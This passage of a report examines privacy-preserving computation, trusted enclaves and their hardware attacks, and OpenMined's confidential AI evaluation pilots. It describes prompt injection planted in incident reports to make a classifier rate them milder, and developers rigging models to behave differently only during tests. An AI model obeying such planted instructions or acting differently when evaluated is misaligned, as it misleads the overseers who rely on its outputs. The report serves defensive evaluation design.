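They would rather have used the actual correlation between losses and maturity, but say the tools for this are still under development. A system that only adds could in principle compute it, because each firm could multiply its own loss by its own rating before encrypting the product. With losses at only three firms, though, the correlation wouldn't have meant much.

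### What the researchers could not see

SCRAM's researchers never saw an individual record, so they couldn't look for missing values, misplaced decimal points or answers that made no sense. In the 25-firm computation, the software ran a checksum test on each file before the firm could upload it. This can catch some errors in the file, but not a badly estimated loss. The firms also rated their own controls, and Reynolds and colleagues expect that firms judged them differently.

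The researchers knew the losses only in bands. Two firms had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000, and the third had lost between $5,000 and $50,000. The two incidents at one firm appeared as a single amount. Given the total of $580,000, the largest of the three losses could have been anywhere from $265,000 to $500,000. The researchers used $450,000 for their curve.

The losses attributed to each control suggest that this was too high. They fit exactly if one firm lost $300,000 through four controls, another lost $235,000 through one, and the third lost $45,000 through three. Other splits may be possible, but the example shows that the released figures can reveal more about individual firms than intended. *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, demonstrates this weakness for the platform in general.

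The bands also limited a simulation of how large a single incident might be. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the four incidents belonged in each band, so they assumed that 75% of incidents were small and 25% large, as they had seen in other sectors. Of 10,000 simulated incidents, 12% cost more than $500,000 and 1% cost more than $1 million. Those percentages depend heavily on the assumed split, which didn't come from the 25 firms.

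### Towns and Boston employers

*Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) uses data that the same platform collected from 83 municipalities. Weitzner, one of the researchers, dates the survey to June 2022 in the lecture slides *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (2024), and puts the chance of an incident at 1.6% a year, with an average loss of $157,688. A town with average security would expect to lose about $2,523 a year. Towns don't compete with each other as companies do, which may be why so many took part.

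Nobody appears to have published another SCRAM computation since these papers came out in 2024. *The MIT-IBM CloudSec 16*, a benchmark of cloud security for financial companies, could supply the questions for one, because its designers intended it for use with the platform.

Researchers at Boston University built an MPC system for the Boston Women's Workforce Council that let employers pool statistics on their employees' roles, salaries and gender. According to *McFIL* (2023), the system ran a simple statistical test on each comparable role across the companies while keeping every salary private. The aim was to measure wage discrimination without any company having to reveal that it was at fault. This matters for recruitment because a company might contribute a bad number to a citywide figure that it would never publish under its own name. The protection covers the inputs, but the output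 can still reveal something about them. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) starts from the Boston studies to measure how much an average salary reveals.

### How AI developers compare

Six frontier developers would be about as many participants as SCRAM had in 2020, so the small number doesn't rule out a useful result. The number of incidents also matters, since six very large companies with 49 incidents could identify their most expensive failures, while 25 smaller ones with four incidents had to draw a curve through three points. AI developers would probably do better to count near misses as well as harmful incidents, if only to have enough events to analyse.

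AI developers would have more trouble agreeing on what to count. SCRAM's researchers took their questions from existing lists. The 2020 list came from the Center for Internet Security, and the 22 controls used with the 25 firms came from a 2021 White House executive order and ransomware memo. Measuring losses in dollars also gave the firms a common unit. Even so, Reynolds and colleagues name the lack of standard definitions as one of the main difficulties in modelling cyber risk. AI developers have no comparable list of agreed safeguards, and a near miss has no obvious dollar value. They could start as the 2020 companies did, by lending staff to help write the questions.

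Someone also has to bring the participants together. MIT did this itself in 2020, an existing ISAO supplied the 25 firms, and the Boston council recruited employers. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate for AI because its members already have an information-sharing agreement. But those members are the developers themselves, so they might still want a university or government institute to run the software.

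Each of the 25 firms received a spreadsheet in which it could enter its own figures privately and see how its controls compared with the group's, along with an estimate of its annual risk. An AI developer would have little reason to take part if it got back only a total, such as a count of 41 incidents. Its safety team would find it much more useful to compare how thoroughly other developers test their models before release, or how often their safeguards fail.

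Weitzner proposes giving companies a safe harbour from liability for a cyberattack if they have set aside enough money to cover their expected risk, calculated from their peers' losses and their own defences. AI developers withhold incident data partly for fear of lawsuits, so legal protection of this kind might give them a stronger incentive to share it than a benchmark would. But it would also give them a reason to report fewer incidents, since a lower industry average would reduce the amount each had to set aside.

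## Trusted enclaves: computing on hardware whose operator cannot see the data

MPC protects the six counts by never giving any one server enough information to read them. With a trusted enclave, a single computer receives all six counts and adds them up in the ordinary way. The processor encrypts the memory it uses, so the company that runs the machine can't read the counts.

Chip makers sell trusted enclaves under the name confidential computing. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a shared server. NVIDIA offers similar protection on its H100 GPUs, and Amazon offers cloud customers its own design, Nitro Enclaves.

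### The six counts inside an enclave

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how organisations that distrust each other can share an enclave. The six developers could follow much the same procedure.

An enclave's protection starts with unique secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

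Suppose a university rents a server with such a chip from a cloud company and starts an enclave on it. The chip generates a temporary key, different from its signing key, and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. A technician who examined the memory or the disk would find only scrambled data.

The enclave's software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that does the counting. Before handing over control, each layer measures the next by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. These layers and the chip make up the trusted computing base, all the hardware, firmware and software that must be sound for the enclave's guarantees to hold. A flaw in any layer could expose the counts. The counting program would be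 tiny, since it only has to accept one number from each developer, check that it lies between 0 and 200, and publish the sum. Almost everything else is general-purpose software that the developers didn't write.

Each developer then asks for an attestation report, which the chip signs with its private key. The report contains the measurements and a public key that the enclave generated when it started. Before sending anything, developer C checks three things:

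- The signature has to match the manufacturer's certificates, or the report might not come from a genuine chip.
- The report has to include a random number that C has just supplied. Otherwise the host could pass off an old report as a new one.
- The measurements have to match the ones C expects. C, or an auditor it trusts, can work these out by rebuilding the software from its public source code.

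If the university had added a line of code that saved a copy of every count, the measurements would not match and C would not send its count of 12.

C can't rebuild the lowest layers because the manufacturer keeps that code secret, so C has to trust them. The report does record their version, which lets C refuse a machine with outdated firmware. Trask, Messing and colleagues add that every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard for an operator to prepare a weakened version for one victim.

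Once the checks pass, C encrypts its count of 12 for the enclave and sends it. The other five developers do the same. The program decrypts the counts, adds them up and publishes the total, 41, with a signed report. A regulator could check the signature to confirm that the agreed program produced the total, whereas the simple additive protocol gives outsiders no such evidence. After publication, the enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key, which leaves any remaining data unreadable.

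The university's only special power is to switch the enclave off. Once a developer has sent its count, it can't block the total by going offline, as it could if the developers had split a decryption key among the six of them.

Attestation doesn't protect against every risk. If the enclave allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the developers had checked it, so its operating system has to have logins disabled. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a user can also verify a genuine enclave and still send data to a different, compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected real systems, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages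 privately. The scheme in *Double Blind Evals* ties the attestation to the connection through the public key inside the attestation report, and it isn't clear whether that is enough.

### Computations that MPC makes expensive

Inside the enclave the counts are plain numbers, so any ordinary program can process them. It can find the median by sorting six numbers. A rule that releases the total only if at least four developers had incidents takes one line of code, whereas Veugen and colleagues had to design a protocol around binary digits for the same rule.

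The bigger gain is that an enclave can handle text. The MPC protocols described so far start from numbers, so each developer has to sort its own incidents into categories first, and six developers may well classify the same kind of event differently. A language model inside the enclave could sort all 41 reports using one set of categories, and the program would publish only the counts. The model might also detect that C and F had described the same attacker in different words, which hash matching can't do.

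*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for funding agencies, in which a language model scores grant applications inside an enclave. Bicakci rejects cryptographic alternatives for now because homomorphic encryption is several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models, and MPC has similar overheads plus communication that grows with the size of the model. Enclaves are already used for this kind of work. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, runs a language model inside an Intel TDX machine and publishes which software versions it has approved.

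For each application, Bicakci's system would produce a signed record linking the original document, the version the model read, the model, the scoring rules and the result. An equivalent record for incident reports would show that the agreed model had applied the agreed categories to unaltered reports, but not that it had sorted them correctly. Nobody could read all the reports to check, so the developers would want to test the model on invented reports first. Each developer could also review how the model had classified its own incidents.

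A developer could hide instructions in an incident report to make the incident look milder, just as a grant applicant could hide them in an application to raise its score. Even honest developers' reports would cause this problem, because a report about a malicious prompt will often quote it. Bicakci suggests stripping out hidden text, flagging passages that look like instructions, and keeping a record of what the software found. In that design the cleaning happens outside the enclave, which is fine for an agency entitled to read the applications. Cleaning incident reports there would expose their text to the host, so the developers would have to move the cleaning software into the enclave and add it to the trusted computing base.

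### Measured overheads

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that runs a language model in an enclave. They designed it for cases where an auditor wants to keep its safety tests secret and a company won't hand over its model.

The company can first have an enclave compress the model by storing its numbers with less precision, and publish a signed record that links the compressed version to the original. For the audit, the company and the auditor each check a new enclave's attestation report. The company then sends the enclave the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off area where untrusted code can't interfere with the rest of the system. It then publishes a single score in a public log, with hashes of the model and the tests. Members of the public who later use the model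 can get signed evidence that an answer came from the audited version.

Developers could use the same kind of log for incident counts, but they shouldn't publish a plain hash of each count, because anyone could hash every number from 0 to 200 and see which one matched C's. If C attached a long random number to its 12 before hashing, nobody could do this, and C could still prove to an auditor what it had submitted.

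The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on four setups. A token is a word or part of a word. The last column gives the accuracy on a test of general knowledge.

| Setup | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
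| Enclave with 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary machine with 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary machine with 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than an ordinary machine. But it cost 2.2 times as much per token, mostly because it needed a machine twice the size and could use only half of its cores. The paper puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary four-core machine. Using the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The lower accuracy seems to come from the compression and a shorter context, since the ordinary machines did no better.

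Most of this overhead would disappear if the model ran in a GPU enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version could reduce the overhead to about five times. Trask, Messing and colleagues, who ran one of Google's Gemini models in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, give a figure of less than 5%, but they take it from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. Neither figure comes from an independent measurement of a GPU enclave.

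Speed hardly matters for a yearly risk statistic. If each of the 41 reports were 2,000 tokens long, the enclave would process 82,000 tokens, which would take about 12 hours at the prototype's speed and cost less than $5. A GPU would need about seven minutes. Adding up six numbers would cost practically nothing. Model size is a more serious limit. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues reported that enclaves couldn't yet span several GPUs, and Trask, Messing and colleagues still list large clusters as a next step. A model small enough for one enclave may make more mistakes when it sorts the reports.

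### Who has to be trusted

According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, a cloud operator and a chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave, because the operator has the machine and the maker can certify a fake chip as genuine. The developers can rely on the result if they think these two have too little reason to collude. The argument fails if anyone else obtains the secrets in the chip or the maker's certification keys, because they could then sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist.

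Sometimes the same company makes the enclave hardware and operates it, so it could compromise the enclave without colluding with anyone. Amazon, for example, designs Nitro Enclaves and runs the cloud that hosts them, so customers have to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware and letting each party choose which attestation to trust. That makes the result harder to fake, but it also puts the confidential data in several enclaves, and a break in any one of them would expose all of it.

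*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, includes the further condition that whoever physically holds the machine must not tamper with the hardware. In a commercial cloud, the company that owns the building usually runs the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines. The customer therefore distrusts the company's software but trusts its staff not to attach anything to the circuit boards. An operator willing to tamper wouldn't need the chip maker's help. The condition seemed reasonable while such attacks were expensive, and earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000.

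### Attacks on enclave hardware in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers showed that an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine, could defeat the encryption much more cheaply. Server enclaves are vulnerable because their designers gave up some safeguards to protect more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers could protect 512 megabytes, while the server version can protect a terabyte. In the server version, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and the processor can't tell whether the memory holds the latest value or an old one.

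Two groups published attacks on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, observed encrypted memory, while Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interfered with it. Intel acknowledged that either method could expose SGX's attestation keys. Battering RAM also worked against AMD's SEV-SNP, and its device cost $50, according to The Hacker News (2025). Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a cost range of $50 to $1,000 for the two devices.

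TEE.fail, which the WireTap researchers and a colleague disclosed in October 2025, extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Their second-hand equipment cost less than $1,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign valid reports for software running outside any enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running AI workloads without protection, and they took signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. If a host had such an attestation key, all three of developer C's checks would pass, and C would send its 12 to an unprotected program.

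The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), which describes the attack as taking three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts it at about 15 minutes. A cloud operator controls the operating system and has enough time to carry out the attack.

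The most recent physical attack, DDRop, became public in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to build a device that makes a processor keep using outdated data. Installing it took only one brief visit to the server. On Intel TDX, the researchers forged the measurements in an attestation report so that their own virtual machine could pass for a trusted one. They could also read another customer's memory, but only in TDX's default mode. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's chips.

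Intel and AMD both say their products aren't meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats an earlier statement to that effect, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel has indicated that a software update can't change the encryption hardware in existing chips, so it couldn't easily fix the problem even if it wanted to. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the personal-computer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because of its performance. The paper concludes that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic for now.

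The makers can't offer the same defence for attacks that need no physical access, since AMD's SEV-SNP is meant to keep out a malicious host's software. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets a malicious host read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines or forge their attestation reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data from them through the processor's cache, and AMD has assigned it an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. Both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine (Khandelwal, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, The Hacker News). A cloud operator would ordinarily control both. The researchers demonstrated the attacks in a laboratory.

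| Attack | Hardware affected | Access needed | Cost of device |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Physical | At most $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | $50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's attestation | Physical, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | One brief visit, and control of the host's software | $159 |
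| Skyfall (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | None |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | None |

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another software-only attack, which extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. As the title implies, a machine can prove that it has the latest firmware and still be insecure.

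### When the host is one of the contributors

Most of these attacks are fairly unlikely against a company that rents a server from a cloud provider with no interest in its data. The AI industry is different because some companies that rent out enclaves, including Google and Microsoft, also develop frontier models.

Suppose developer F runs the cloud that hosts the enclave. F can subtract its own 20 incidents from the total of 41 to find that the other five developers had 21 between them. If it broke the enclave, it would also learn that 12 of those were C's. De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways an outsider might reach a server, including rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders. F already has access because it owns the building and controls the hypervisor. If the six developers used MPC instead and F ran one of the three servers, F would learn nothing beyond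 the total unless both of the other servers colluded with it.

Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, which often let anyone host an enclave, including people who could profit from breaking it. Secret Network, for example, kept a single master key in the enclaves of all its validators, the computers that run the network. The researchers could obtain the key by attacking one machine and then read the whole network's confidential data. A system in which each developer hosted an enclave holding the same key would have the same weakness.

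F would have reason not to spy on its customers. Its cloud business depends on their believing that it doesn't, and a competitor's incident count is hardly worth that risk. Incident reports are more tempting, since they could describe unfixed weaknesses and unreleased models. The chance of getting caught may also be small, because in the DDRop experiments the researchers could restore the victim's memory afterwards and leave its attestation unchanged.

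The simplest precaution is to have someone other than a contributor host the enclave. That favours a cloud company with no frontier model, and *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres make it harder to attach an interposer. A server in an unguarded university room would be more neutral but easier to reach. The developers would also need evidence that the machine was where the host claimed, because an ordinary attestation report doesn't give its location. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have started checking locations or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure buildings.

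For plain counts, the developers could combine enclaves with secret sharing. Each would split its count among three enclaves on different makers' hardware, in different companies' buildings. Breaking one enclave would then reveal only random-looking shares. This doesn't work for incident reports, because the language model has to read the whole text in one place.

Developers could instead run the agreed model on their own reports, each in an enclave on its own premises, and use MPC to add up the category counts. Bicakci similarly suggests running the language model in an enclave and combining the scores with cryptography. No report would leave the company that wrote it. A developer could still break its own enclave, but it would see only its own data and could at most submit false numbers, which it could also do by leaving incidents out. However, the model could no longer notice when two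 developers had reported the same attack.

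## OpenMined's pilots with AI developers and governments

Before an enclave or an MPC protocol could produce an industry total, six competitors would have to agree on a program, check it and release the result together. The nonprofit OpenMined has been building software for this kind of agreement since 2017. Its main product, PySyft, is an open-source Python library. A researcher writes a question as code and sends it through PySyft to an organisation that holds private data. The organisation reads the code and decides whether to run it. If it does, the researcher gets the answer without seeing the data.

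Participants wrote most of the published accounts of OpenMined's pilots. Beers and Toner's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the earlier pilots from outside. It isn't entirely independent either, because they wrote it at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined lists among the early funders and supporters in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

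### Recommendation algorithms and official statistics

The Christchurch Call is a coalition of more than 120 governments, online services and civil society groups against extremist content online. It began after the 2019 terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand. In 2022 it launched an initiative to develop software that would let outside researchers study recommendation algorithms. In the first phase, in 2023, OpenMined worked with the French video platform Dailymotion and ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn.

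Researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured suggestive videos. The dataset that Dailymotion uploaded to a secure server linked each video's details, such as its title and tags, to a measure of how strongly the algorithm recommended it. Dailymotion also gave the researchers mock data, invented records with the same structure as the real ones, so that they could write and test their code. The researchers sent Dailymotion their code with an explanation of the analysis, and Dailymotion approved it. The researchers found that the algorithm didn't disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. According to Beers and Toner, keeping the data hidden spared both sides an extensive legal review.

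This is OpenMined's simplest arrangement, and it works because only one side has information to keep secret. Dailymotion could read all of the researchers' code and could have refused to run it. The researchers had to trust that the uploaded data were complete.

In 2023 the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that assessed the risks of advanced models, announced a partnership with OpenMined to develop infrastructure for safety research across organisations. OpenMined was one of 11 organisations the Taskforce had signed up by then. Many of the others, such as Apollo Research and RAND, had expertise in particular risks. The Taskforce then became the UK AI Safety Institute, which took part in the 2024 test described below.

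In December 2024 OpenMined also announced a collaboration with the United Nations to open up data held by statistics agencies. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined was helping the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy to analyse their data jointly. This is structurally closer to an industry-wide risk statistic than any of the AI pilots, because several organisations hold private data and want a combined result. But statistical agencies don't compete with one another, and they routinely publish aggregates.

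### Why both sides of an evaluation want privacy

Testing a proprietary AI model is harder than studying Dailymotion's data because the evaluator has secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty with sets. Let Pₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to hide, and Rₑ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let Pₑ and Rₘ be the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

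Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

The owner wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and its training data. The evaluator may need some of these to interpret the results. For example, GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in a specialised graphics language is less impressive if its training data included many similar drawings, as it may have. The evaluator wants to hide its test prompts and scoring methods, because a developer could train a model on them and get a misleadingly good score.

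Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars used steering position, speed and other signals to recognise an emissions test and changed their behaviour. The engineers knew what to look for because the test procedure was public. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is happening and runs the model itself. Even a developer with no interest in the prompts themselves may want to monitor the evaluator's activity to make sure the evaluator stays within the agreed limits, and that would expose the prompts.

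Evaluators normally send their prompts through the developer's own interface and rely on a promise not to record them. They can't check that the developer keeps this promise, and they have little bargaining power because the developer can withdraw from a voluntary evaluation. For this reason, the designers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld their fully private set.

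One reasonable objection to so much secrecy is that the public can't judge an evaluation whose methods are hidden. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an accreditation body to vet the evaluators, but the public would then have to trust that body. Another objection is that the developer may be the best source of advice on how to test its model. After an outside group tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access and more information, though they might have to rediscover things the developer already knew. An independent evaluator would probably accept that extra work.

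Their criticism applies to OpenMined's own early designs. A 2023 OpenMined proposal required the model's owner to read and approve all the audit code, as Dailymotion did.

### The 2024 test with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

In 2024 OpenMined tried to protect both sides by moving the evaluation into an enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which they ran with staff from Anthropic and the institute. Instead of secret material, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers.

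Each organisation ran its own PySyft server, which held its asset and a mock version. The enclave, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. A researcher at either organisation could study the mock versions, write the evaluation code and submit it with rules about its inputs, the conditions for running it and who would receive the output. Both organisations reviewed the code and could check the enclave's attestation before approving the run. The enclave received the model and the questions over an encrypted channel, ran the evaluation, sent the result only to the researcher and shut down.

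With everyone on a single call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of that time. Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave, which is consistent with OpenMined's timing but much less precise. Neither figure includes setting up the servers and changing each organisation's firewall rules beforehand.

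The researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which Anthropic would want to hide for one of its own models, and Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. Participants also found the process too technical. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

Beers and Toner seem too optimistic in concluding that the foundational research problems were already solved and that scaling up to the largest models was a matter of engineering. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list hiding the model's architecture as future work, along with addressing a possible leak in large clusters, where the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of the model. A test with public data also couldn't show whether either organisation would trust the system with something valuable.

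### The 2026 double-blind evaluations

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind let Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. AVERI is a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI.

AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the consortium MLCommons maintains. The main collection has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute wrote its own private prompts to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

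This time both sides had something to lose, though Google risked less than it might have. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the cheapest and fastest model in its family, according to Google, and had been on general release for about a year. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues, sets out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its model and the code that runs it, the evaluator gathers its prompts and scoring code, and they agree to work together.
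2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed record of its software.
4. Each can upload a mock model or mock benchmark, which the other downloads and uses to test its code. If the model accepts prompts in a standard format, the developer can simply say which one.
5. Both upload their real assets and code, with any secret passages of the code blacked out.
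6. Each reads the other's code, along with a certificate about the blacked-out passages, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they chose in advance.

The prompts and the model are already inside the enclave when the parties give their approval, so both sides depend on PySyft not to run anything before then.

### Approving code that one side can't read

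The blacked-out passages were the main advance on the 2024 test. In the simplest shared computation in an enclave, the millionaires' problem, two people find out who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Both can read the short program that compares the balances, so neither has to take anything on trust. But a developer's code may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator has no obvious reason to approve a program it can't read, since the program might copy the prompts and send them to the developer.

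Trask, Messing and colleagues rely on the fact that programmers build large programs out of small public ones. A model written with the PyTorch library, for example, is a long series of basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. Anyone can look up what each operation does, and only the way the developer has combined them is secret, so the developer can hide the combination and still prove something about the operations. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages use only operations on an agreed allow-list, which excludes anything that could send data over a network or write them somewhere from which they would be sent. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden code computes, but does learn that it can't send data out. Evaluators can hide parts of their scoring code in the same way.

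This kind of allow-list doesn't prevent every leak. The hidden code produces the answers that leave the enclave, so a dishonest developer could use permitted operations to copy the prompts into them. This would gain the developer nothing if only the evaluator could read the answers. In AVERI's run, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. Leaks of the model to the evaluator are harder to prevent, because hidden scoring code could copy pieces of the model into results the evaluator will receive. The allow-list for scoring code therefore has to exclude operations that could leak the model as well as those that use the network.

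The allow-list also can't show that the hidden code runs the same model the public uses. A developer could add a filter that blocks harmful answers only during the test. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar worry about developers swapping model versions, and suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it.

### What the 2026 evaluations left exposed

Trask, Messing and colleagues concede that the pilot didn't fully use the allow-list. Gemini relied on Google's own versions of some operations, and rewriting it to use only public libraries would have taken too much engineering for this project. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect or allow-list all the code. Google told AVERI this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.

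The enclave's operating system had a different weakness. Its source code is open, Google publishes the measurements that users should expect, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody outside Google can build an identical copy. The evaluators therefore had to rely on Google's published measurements.

Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the operating system, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. The pilot therefore fell short of the technical report's general method, in which each participant verifies the enclave for itself, with no central service.

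Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Given these gaps, it would be safer to say that Google couldn't see them without deliberately subverting its own systems. This is still better than a promise not to keep records, which a company can break by accident, for example if a forgotten log ends up in the next model's training data. Accidental leaks are probably most of the danger for a benchmark, and the pilot probably prevented them even though Google was in the verification path.

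Nobody published a score for Gemini. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a small number of quantitative ones. Outsiders know that the evaluation ran, but can't tell whether it found anything that an ordinary test would have missed. They have to rely on the people who carried it out for the claim that the method works, and half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. Running AILuminate's public practice prompts both inside the enclave and through Google's normal interface would have given readers some results to compare without exposing any secrets.

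Trask, Messing and colleagues found, as in 2024, that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The pilot also did not solve the problem of larger models, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on a single GPU.

### Public and philanthropic support

In March 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, signed a research agreement with OpenMined through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the partners will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. The findings are meant to inform voluntary standards. NIST gives AI's effects on workers and productivity as examples of what evaluators might measure, but doesn't mention incidents or totals across developers. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing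 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

OpenMined depends on grants and donations. It says a multi-year commitment from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving carried its work from early prototypes to the 2026 evaluations. Its early funders and supporters included the Christchurch Call, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta, so some of the companies that outsiders might use PySyft to examine supported its development. The code is open, which limits any influence their support could have had on it.

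A yearly statistic would need steadier funding than a pilot. AVERI took no payment for its evaluation. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind. MINT Research reports that, for larger numbers of audits, Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. Pooled funding would especially suit an industry total, because every developer would be paying for the same result.

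### From one developer to six

Each AI pilot joined one developer to one evaluator, and none combined data from several developers. Some of the work would carry over easily to a risk statistic, and one part would become simpler because the program that adds up six counts contains no trade secrets. All six developers could read every line, and none would need an allow-list. This would remove the first of the gaps acknowledged in the 2026 pilot. The gap would return if a proprietary model sorted the incident reports into categories, but the developers could use a model with public weights instead.

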